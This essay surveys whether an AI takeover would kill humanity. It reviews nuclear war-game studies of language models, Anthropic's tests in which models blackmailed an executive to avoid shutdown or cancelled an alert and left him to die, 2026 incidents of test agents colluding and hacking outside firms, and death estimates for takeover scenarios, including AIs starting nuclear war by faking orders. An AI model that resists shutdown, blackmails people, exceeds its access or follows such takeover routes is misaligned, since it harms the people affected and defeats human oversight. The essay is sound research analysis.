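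Copying minds without consent might give an AI even more control, because whoever runs a digital mind can pause it, edit it or make a thousand copies of it. Suppose the AI scanned your brain without damaging it, started the copy and then killed your body an hour later. You would probably spend that hour feeling that you were about to die, even though some philosophers think a good enough copy of you would be you.

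### What counts as death?

Soares wouldn't count brain recordings or improved imitations of us as survival. Greenblatt, though, counts digital minds as survivors. The essay on a smooth takeoff has "kills us" in its title, but the bad outcomes it describes include forced uploading and people having to give up their humanity faster than they would like. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that, at worst, the most powerful people could upload themselves or wait in a bunker while AIs compete, then take control of whatever their own AIs have won.

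These definitions can make people seem to disagree when they expect the same things. Imagine 100 possible futures. In 20 of them, AIs kill everyone and keep no copies. In 30, they copy everyone without consent and destroy the bodies. In another 30, people are captives but are well looked after, and in the last 20 they are free. Someone who thinks copies are survivors would say that everyone dies in 20 futures, while Soares would probably say 50. Kulveit and colleagues, who count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe, would say that 80 of the futures are existential catastrophes.

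The definition of survival also affects how much an AI would have to care about people. If a stored copy counts, a slight interest in human minds might be enough, because storage would take so few resources. If survival means living on in your own body with your own desires, the AI would have to care about what you consent to. That is a much more specific goal, and closer to what Soares thinks developers don't know how to build.

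If the objection about gentler options succeeds, a superintelligence could get what it wanted without killing people. That would save billions of lives, but the survivors might own a shrinking share of the world, depend on payments they couldn't demand, or live wherever an AI chose to keep them. A commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* doesn't think peaceful disempowerment is necessarily bad, because AIs might deserve to inherit the future as our children do. Even someone who agreed could want humans to have a say in when AIs inherit it and what they leave us, and an AI's decision not to kill us wouldn't give us that say.

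## What do present AI systems do when they could cause harm?

No AI system has yet been in a position to decide whether humanity survives, so researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries and companies and recorded whether they chose violence when they had other options.

### Eight countries for two weeks

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of a language model run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list that ranged from trade talks and disarmament to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models and ran ten simulations from each of three starting points: a calm world, a recent invasion and a recent cyberattack. They didn't tell the models that the world was simulated.

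In the calm world, GPT-4 never used violence and Claude 2.0 hardly ever did. About 2% of GPT-3.5's actions were non-nuclear violence, and another 0.2% were nuclear attacks. Because each simulation contained hundreds of actions, that 0.2% amounted to an average of 1.2 nuclear attacks per simulation by GPT-3.5's countries.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were available in Rivera and colleagues' study and were more common than escalation. The study is best known for finding that all five models escalated, which is also true because it scored each action by how dangerous it was. A nuclear attack added 60 points and a conciliatory action subtracted two, so it took 30 conciliatory actions to cancel out one nuclear attack. This is a sensible way to measure danger, but it doesn't show which kind of action a model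 usually preferred. Every model also built up its armed forces when it could have disarmed, which is better evidence of a bias towards conflict.

The fifth model, GPT-4-Base, had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7% of its actions in the calm world were nuclear attacks. It once explained its decision with the words "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4, which had that training, launched no nuclear attacks.

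These models are now several generations old, and the researchers gave some countries goals that conflicted with others'. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on the study, suspects that language models escalate because the texts they learn from cover conflicts more than crises that ended quietly, according to The Decoder. The team had not tested this explanation when the study came out. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* also describes a 2025 experiment in which some of 12 newer models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and models that were better at reasoning were no safer.

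### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returned all forces to where they had been before the crisis, and the other 21 ran from a diplomatic protest to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities.

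No model made a concession. The models chose to return to their starting positions 45 times (6.9% of their decisions). At least one side launched a tactical nuclear strike, meaning one on a military target, in 95% of the games. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war.

Payne calls the absence of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", but the game's rules make it less puzzling. Whichever side acted more aggressively gained territory, and the wider the gap between the two actions, the more it gained. A big enough lead won the game. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces but didn't reduce the value of victory. A leader who made a concession would therefore usually lose ground and get nothing in return. In the bargaining model of war, two sides can make a deal because fighting destroys something they both want, a reason that Payne's game left out.

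Some of the instructions also pushed the models towards war. In one scenario, they read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that failing to act first meant "certain destruction", so a model that followed its briefing would have had to launch.

GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use all eight times in games with a deadline, but in only one of its six games without one. When it played against itself without a deadline, neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Payne suggests that training had given GPT-5.2 a strong reluctance to escalate, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so he can't be sure that the deadline alone made the difference.

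A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects to how the games handled accidents. Once a side reached the nuclear part of the list, there was a 5–15% chance that the program would replace its choice with a more aggressive one, never a milder one. These accidents happened 46 times and turned two of GPT-5.2's choices into all-out nuclear war. Only Gemini chose such a war deliberately, and only once. The post adds that even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons in at most 11% of its actions. News reports that AIs had used them in 95% of games were accurate, but readers could easily have thought that the models did little else.

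### When the question changes

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which came after Payne's tournament, tested eight models by asking what a country should do in 151 situations written by experts in international relations. The researchers varied which real country was deciding, added sentences that raised the stakes, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers in all.

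In the 76 situations about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of their answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended both no escalation (58% of its answers) and using nuclear weapons (1.9%) more often than any other model.

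A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the questions about escalation. The eight models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. Jensen and colleagues have no answers from human experts to compare with the models', so they can't say whether people would have been more careful.

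*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) came closer to testing whether an AI would choose violence it didn't need. Nine models advised one of two invented nations competing for a resource. Only the nation they advised had nuclear weapons, and its rival couldn't retaliate. In one version, the advised nation already held 55% of the resource to its rival's 10%, and would win in the final round whatever happened. The models could do nothing, use diplomacy, send in conventional forces or destroy the rival nation.

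Each model faced this choice 30 times in English. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched every time. Gemini Flash 3 launched in 79% of runs, Gemini Pro 3.1 in 53%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 7%. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched. (Thirty runs can't rule out a fairly high rate. A model that launched 9% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of never launching in 30 runs.)

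In one run, Claude Sonnet justified a launch by writing, "The marginal cost of launching is zero, and it eliminates all residual risk." This is very close to the argument that an indifferent superintelligence would kill people even if they posed almost no danger to it. But when Touchent asked the same question in Japanese, Claude Sonnet never launched, and it often wrote about the moral cost of killing millions of people, though the prompt didn't mention morality in either language.

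The experiment made launching very attractive. In the prompt, Touchent told the models that their leaders expected them to win, attached no downside to launching, and described the exercise as an academic game. He used this framing because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when he asked them directly about using nuclear weapons.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these 2026 studies, and its behaviour varied enormously.

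| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country in a crisis | 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a country in a crisis | 8 of 8 games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a real country | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent, already winning | Advise a player in a game, in English | 30 of 30 runs |

The rates aren't directly comparable, because a model has many chances to launch in a long game but only one when answering a single question. Even so, GPT-5.2 did what suited each task, so it is hard to tell from these results whether it is inclined to violence.

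### Blackmail and a locked room

In the nuclear experiments, the models acted on behalf of a country. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested what models would do when their own position was at stake. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers control of an invented firm's email. In the best-known test, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta each did so in 80, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79.

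The researchers then tested a deadly version of the scenario, in which the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen and an automatic alert was about to call for help. The model could cancel the alert, although the company had given it that power only for false alarms. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs, leaving him to die. Anthropic called this setup extremely contrived and said it didn't expect companies to give current models such a role.

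Anthropic's report, quoted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), attributes the harmful behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion. The models wrote out reasons for what they did, often admitting that it was wrong. But the researchers had deliberately limited the models' options so that they could either do harm or fail.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's safety tests, reports that the model strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, such as sending pleas to the people in charge. The testers had to close off those routes to make blackmail common. The experiment therefore shows what some models do when persuasion isn't available, but it doesn't show that they would choose blackmail when they could try persuasion instead.

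The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs when it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% when it said it was being tested. This is some evidence that the model wasn't just playing along with a story, since recognising the fiction should then have made it more willing to do harm. The evidence isn't conclusive because the researchers couldn't assign those beliefs at random, and whatever led the model to call a run real may also have made blackmail more likely.

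Newer models have done much better in these tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, almost never behaved this way. But the model also often wrote that it was being tested, and its misbehaviour increased somewhat when researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising tests. A low score could therefore mean that a model had become safer, that it had learned to recognise these tests, or both.

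### The break-ins of 2026

In its 2025 report, Anthropic said it knew of no case of this kind of misalignment outside experiments. A year later, AI agents at two laboratories had broken into other organisations' real computers.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a test of their hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, described the attack in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

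Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. Malicious software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

The harm in these cases was intrusion, not physical violence. The agents had been set hacking tasks, so their hacking isn't surprising, but it is worrying that they went on to attack people who had nothing to do with the test. The Hugging Face attack is an example of instrumental reasoning, because the agents had no apparent grudge against the company and broke in to get information that would help with their task. This gives some support to the claim that a capable AI will take what it finds useful without permission, but much less to the claim that it would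 kill, since these agents had no obvious way to hurt anyone and nothing to gain by it.

The number of agents involved also matters because some people hope that AIs will protect us from other AIs. At Hugging Face, more than half of the agents joined in, though about 500 did not.

People have already died in incidents involving AI. For *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched three public databases and found well over 30 fatal accidents with self-driving or partly self-driving vehicles, though it was often unclear whether the automatic system was on at the time. Others died after following bad directions from a navigation app, and families and journalists have linked a few suicides to conversations with chatbots. There were also about 15 military incidents, and in nearly all of them a human decided to attack. Possible exceptions include a drone that allegedly attacked people in Libya without an operator's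 decision. Most of the deaths happened because machines failed or people relied on them too much, and none of the cases involved an AI that killed people to get or keep power.

### Do the experiments exaggerate the danger or hide it?

A language model learns to continue text in a plausible way, and a story about a nuclear standoff or a cheating executive with a secret usually ends badly. Violent machines are also common in the fiction that models learn from. When a prompt sets up a war game and demands victory, an aggressive answer may reflect the conventions of war games more than the model's own tendencies. The huge differences between GPT-5.2's results are good evidence for this.

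But an AI that is playing a role can still do real damage. An agent playing a hacker could break into a company's servers, and a powerful AI that people had given control of weapons could kill people while acting out a thriller. The role-playing explanation is reassuring only if an AI doesn't play such roles when the situation is real, and the results from Claude Opus 4 give little reason to expect that.

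There are also reasons to think present systems look gentler than a superintelligence would. Their restraint depends on training whose effects may be superficial. GPT-4-Base was far more violent than the trained GPT-4, and Claude Sonnet refused to discuss a nuclear strike but recommended one when Touchent called the scenario a game. Today's models also depend on people for computers and electricity, and a weak AI has reasons to cooperate that a much stronger one wouldn't have. None of the experiments gave a model secure control of the world to see how it would treat people.

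The blackmail and the break-ins nonetheless count against any confident claim that AI systems will naturally avoid harm. It is also hard to claim confidently that they will naturally choose violence, because nuclear use made up less than 2% of the answers in the largest study, and Claude Opus 4 preferred to send pleas until researchers took that option away.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

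A better test would give an AI a goal it could reach either violently or gently, and would vary how much it had to give up to be gentle. Touchent's experiment comes closest, because it also had versions in which holding back could lose the game. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when its side was ahead or level, but it launched in 90% of runs when its side would otherwise lose. But no gentle route led to victory in that last version, and three versions are too few to measure how much a model would give up to avoid violence.

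Suppose a model manages a simulated mine with a village on top of the ore. It can extract 1,000 tonnes by flooding the village and killing the people who live there, or extract less by digging around them. The researchers first set the yield from digging around the village at 990 tonnes, then lower it. If the model digs around the village when it can get 990 tonnes but floods it when it can get only 900, the most ore it will give up to spare the villagers is between 1% and 10% of the total. The researchers could also test whether the model cares even slightly about the villagers by checking whether it would give up one gram of ore, a billionth of the total, to spare them.

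The researchers could then change one thing at a time, such as whether the villagers can sabotage the mine, or whether the model can buy their land or persuade them to move. In some runs, they would omit killing from the list of options to see whether the model came up with it. In others, they would mention the village only in a survey map, to see whether the model checked who lived there before flooding the valley. That last version would test whether the model causes deaths as a by-product, which the nuclear and blackmail experiments hardly test.

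No published study seems to have combined these features. Such a study wouldn't be expensive, since Touchent ran a similar design with nine models and four languages. A single result wouldn't tell us much about a superintelligence, since a model might spare the village only because it had learned that people like that answer. Researchers would learn more by repeating the test on each new generation, before and after safety training, and in settings that the model couldn't easily recognise as a test. If models would give up less and less ore as they became more capable, that would be a reason to worry well before any of them ran a real mine.

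## How many people would die if AIs took power?

Nobody has seen an AI with secure control of the world, so every figure for how many people it would kill is a guess. They are still worth comparing, because making one requires deciding how much weight to give the arguments about resources, resistance and kindness.

### With and without a takeover

Some estimates of how many people would die assume that AIs take over, while others include the chance that they don't. Christiano has put the chance of a takeover at 22% and the chance that most people die because of one at 11%, so he thinks that if AIs did take over, the odds of most people dying would be about even. Someone who saw only the 11% might think he expects takeovers to be fairly harmless. He also gives a 9% chance that most people die for other reasons around the time powerful AI arrives, such as a more destructive war. He warns that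 his numbers change from one day to the next.

People often blur this distinction by talking about "P(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe. A participant in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, an online discussion, complains that the term could refer to an AI takeover, human extinction or the loss of everything valuable in the future. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, an essay criticising Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives a P(doom) of 2.6% and defines it as the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. We can't tell from that figure how many deaths its author would expect after a takeover.

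Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that everyone would die. They predict that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). Yudkowsky also told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. If Yudkowsky expects this to happen through a takeover, he must be at least 99.5% sure of every step, including that the AIs would kill Roose after winning.

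Kraus thinks such confidence is premature because three questions are unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. But he doesn't ask whether an AI that succeeded would spare anyone.

### Greenblatt's calculation

Greenblatt does ask, and he gives the most detailed estimate in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He guesses that a takeover would have a 25% chance of causing human extinction within 300 years. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. Expected deaths are therefore

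0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%,

which he rounds to 50%. This is an average over very different futures, not a prediction that half of humanity would die. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and he first wrote them to explain why he expected many more deaths than someone else did.

He considers three causes of death, the largest of which is industrial expansion. He starts with an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, either because they cared or because someone else would compensate them for it. He puts the chance that a small motivation wouldn't be enough at 20%, then lowers it to 15% because some AIs might care much more. The chance that the AIs have enough motivation is then 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%. He also allows for AIs that might not want to industrialise quickly, and ends up with a 25% chance that industrial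 expansion kills a high proportion of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Adding cases in which it kills a smaller proportion, he expects it to kill about 30% of people on average.

If industrial expansion doesn't wipe people out, he expects the takeover itself to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. These deaths would come from fighting, failed takeover attempts and killings meant to secure the AIs' power.

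Finally, the AIs might want to kill people or do something equally bad to them. Humans feature so heavily in an AI's training that it could acquire a strange desire specifically about them. Greenblatt thinks an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific, so he gives only an 8% chance of many deaths from this cause and a 4% chance of extinction.

He doesn't show exactly how he combined these figures, but treating the causes as independent comes very close to his total. Suppose that hostility kills 7% of people on average. Then the proportion who survive all three causes is

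0.70 × 0.75 × 0.93 ≈ 0.49,

and about 51% die. The table shows how that total would change if one cause disappeared or became twice as deadly.

| Cause | Average share of people it kills | Total deaths without it | Total deaths if it killed twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 30% | 30% | 72% |
| The takeover itself | 25% | 35% | 67% |
| Active hostility | 7% | 48% | 55% |

Industrial expansion matters most, though not by much. But Greenblatt's figure for it depends heavily on the 85% chance that AIs would have some motivation to spare people. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* put that chance at no more than 10–15%, mostly because of possible trade with aliens. At 12.5%, the chance of enough motivation would fall from 72% to about 11%. If industrial expansion then killed 80% of people on average, total deaths would rise from 51% to 86%. Disagreement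 about whether AIs would care slightly about people could therefore explain most of the gap between Greenblatt and people who expect nearly everyone to die.

Greenblatt later became a little more pessimistic. In a comment, he estimated perhaps a 35% chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity or do something similarly bad to them, and perhaps a 25% chance of something effectively like extinction. He said much of his change of view came from uncertainty about what counts as extinction.

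A commenter thought Greenblatt had underestimated deaths from the takeover itself, because countries already have thousands of nuclear weapons pointed at each other. The commenter argued that an AI could start a nuclear war by breaking into military software or faking human orders, and would need only enough robots, power and factories to rebuild afterwards. Greenblatt replied that a large nuclear war would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity. He expected fewer than a billion people to die in the initial exchange and saw no strong argument that nuclear winter would kill far more. The commenter accepted that their information on nuclear winter was probably well out of date.

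### Other people's numbers

Christiano made a less detailed estimate in a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*. He said a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but the chance was more like 50% than 99%. He also thought Soares had done a bad job of explaining why the chance wasn't more like 1%.

Another commenter in that thread, apparently Greenblatt, first gave a 50% chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, and a two-thirds chance that, in that case, they would kill everyone. When someone asked why the first number was so high, the commenter lowered it to about a third after a bit more thought. An edit to the original comment lowers it again, to 20%, and gives a 40% chance that more than half of people would die.

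In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a collection of brief forum posts, Levin responds to Greenblatt's notes. He gives a 29% chance that superintelligence wipes people out or leaves only a tiny fraction of them alive in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures include cases where AIs don't take over. If they do, he expects about 89% of people to die.

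Levin doesn't show how he got from the first set of numbers to the 89%. But it is what you get if takeovers make up exactly the 37 cases in 100 where more than 1% of people die, and half of humanity dies in the 8 intermediate cases:

(29 + 4) / 37 ≈ 89%.

That calculation doesn't include takeovers that kill hardly anyone. If AIs also took power without bloodshed in another 10 cases out of 100, average deaths after a takeover would fall to 33/47, or about 70%. His figure may therefore be high partly because of what he counts as a takeover.

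| Whose estimate | What it assumes has happened | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | AI takeover | 50% of people die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction |
| Christiano | AI takeover | About a 50% chance of billions of deaths |
| Commenter, after revision | AI takeover | 40% chance that over half die, 20% chance that over 99% die |
| Levin | AI takeover | 89% of people die on average |
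| Yudkowsky and Soares | Someone builds a superintelligence with roughly current techniques | Everyone dies |
| Christiano | Nothing | 11% chance that most people die because of a takeover |
| Levin | Nothing | 29% chance that all or nearly all people die or live in captivity |

### Could an AI kill only half of humanity?

Levin expects either few deaths or nearly total extermination, and he compares this to plane crashes. Most airliner accidents kill nobody. About half of fatal accidents kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill something like 35% or 50% of the passengers, because very few combinations of speed and angle produce an impact that about half the passengers can survive. Similarly, he argues, only a narrow range of abilities and intentions would lead a superintelligence to kill about half of humanity. Within a few decades of Hiroshima, people had enough nuclear weapons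 to destroy a city centre tens of thousands of times over, and a superintelligence might likewise acquire enough weapons to kill humanity many times over.

Unlike passengers on a crashing plane, people live on different continents and under different governments, so a disaster could kill only some of them. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europeans, and the nuclear war that Greenblatt describes would also kill a large minority. An AI could also leave many people alive if it released a virus just to throw governments into chaos, or if it massacred people in the few countries it couldn't control.

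Levin also argues that deaths can rise sharply once defences fail. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they run out of beds, and then deaths can rise more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy, but massacres may follow if it loses. He expects people either to detect and defeat a hostile superintelligence early or to lose the armies, power grids and factories that protect them from extermination.

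Even then, killers don't always manage to kill everyone they target. The Holocaust killed about two-thirds of Europe's Jews, and Germany's defeat saved many of the rest. Levin could fairly reply that no outside army would stop an AI that had already defeated everyone. His argument is therefore stronger for a completed takeover than for an attempt that people interrupt.

He also doubts that billions could die as a by-product while the rest survived. People who realised that the oceans were about to boil would fight desperately, which would give the AI a reason to exterminate them. The AI would leave billions dead and billions alive only if it cared enough about people to give something up to spare some of them, but not enough to mind killing the others.

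Greenblatt, however, suggests that an AI could expand at full speed until it could build shelters, then pause while it rounded people up. Many people would resist, but an AI that could move eight billion people into shelters might have little to fear from them. Levin's argument works best for an AI that people could still seriously hurt.

Levin also questions whether a rogue AI would weigh its options at all. He says when today's systems defy people, they have usually slipped into a hallucinatory, psychotic or knowingly malicious persona. He imagines a superintelligence so disturbed by the result of a physics experiment that it sets out to kill everyone, even at great risk to itself. This is a good reason not to rely too much on calculations about how many galaxies an AI would give up to save us. But an irrational AI could also make mistakes that let people stop it, and its delusions needn't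 involve killing anyone.

### Would anyone be left?

In 2022, forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, which the organisers defined as leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. The world has about 8.3 billion people, so an AI would have to kill more than 99.9999% of them to meet that definition. A virus that killed 99.9% would leave 8.3 million survivors, more than the population of Denmark.

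According to *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an AISafety.info article, one participant in the tournament said that perhaps the most common argument there against extinction was that killing so many people is incredibly difficult. Many people live in remote, harsh places that might escape a nuclear or biological attack, and an AI with no reason to fear them might not bother to hunt them down.

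According to the article, survivors would still have to live with whatever the AI did next. A nuclear explosion has a limited radius and some people are immune to a pandemic, but an AI's industry could keep growing until it ran short of matter or energy. The AI might even cool the Earth almost to absolute zero so its computers would run more efficiently. Herders in a remote mountain valley could survive the attack and then die from the change in climate.

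The forecasters and the article can both be right, because the forecasters' argument is about killing people as a means to an end and the article's reply is about people dying as a side effect. Greenblatt's estimates fit this reading, since he gives a 15% chance of extinction from industrial expansion but only 5% from the takeover itself.

The article's reply assumes that the AI keeps growing and cares only about something alien to us. The article accepts that people might survive if the AI cared about them even a little. But keeping a few thousand people in one shelter would be much easier than housing eight billion. An AI that wanted only to preserve the species might therefore let nearly everyone die, as in the zoo-like outcome that Levin groups with extinction.

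### Is it misleading to say that everyone dies?

Soares cares most about whether the universe has a wonderful future, and he says he hasn't thought in great depth about how many people would survive a takeover. A commenter on his post found this troubling, arguing that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If they would probably live, the commenter said, telling them they would almost certainly die could frighten them into supporting a cause that matters more to the speaker than to them. The commenter compared this to climate activists falsely claiming that missing the next emissions target would soon kill everyone.

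The commenter worried that Soares might have checked a claim less carefully than he would have if it had been inconvenient for him, but didn't accuse him of lying.

Soares denied misleading anyone. He had meant only to explain why a completely indifferent AI would kill people, and he added a sentence to the top of the post to make this clearer. He agreed that he shouldn't say humanity would die if he meant that it would be stuck in the solar system with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely. The commenter pointed out that people could survive with a small share of the universe's resources without being confined or primitive.

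Soares also defended leaving out remote possibilities, such as aliens bringing us back from stored records. He said most people believe in some kind of afterlife but warn their friends about deadly dangers without mentioning it. That's a reasonable defence of ignoring alien rescuers, but not of ignoring the chance that an AI would leave people alive, which Christiano and Greenblatt consider substantial.

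He also doubted that people care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones, and guessed that they would change their minds if they thought about it more. Even if he is right, people need an accurate idea of their chances of survival to decide what matters to them.

At least one reader had wrongly thought that other people considered extinction by far the most likely result of unaligned AI, probably more than 90% of the possibilities. This reader was surprised by how much the commenters disagreed, and no longer knew what people meant by P(doom).

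### Would a better estimate change what people do?

Greenblatt thinks it's implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. But he says that whether it would kill 25% of people or 90% "probably shouldn't alter your actions much", because in both cases humans would lose control and the long-term future would probably be much worse. Levin agrees that the dispute shouldn't affect most people's decisions, and Christiano says that a 10% chance of billions of deaths would be as unacceptable to him as a 90% chance.

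This seems right for someone deciding whether to work on AI safety. It is less convincing for decisions that would put many lives at risk to prevent a takeover. Suppose a government thinks a rival country's AI project has a 30% chance of ending in a takeover, and could stop it only with a war that would kill 15% of humanity. If a takeover would kill 25% of people, letting the project continue would kill 7.5% on average, half as many as the war. If a takeover would kill 90%, the average would be 27%, and the war would save lives. A government that cared mostly about humanity's long-term future might fight in both cases, but one that cared mostly about people alive today would need to know which estimate was closer to the truth.

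Greenblatt also notes that some measures could save lives even if they didn't prevent a takeover in the long run. For example, better defences against engineered viruses might stop an early rogue AI from killing millions of people in a failed takeover attempt. Such defences are more valuable the more deaths someone expects from the struggle for power, as opposed to the industrial growth that follows it.
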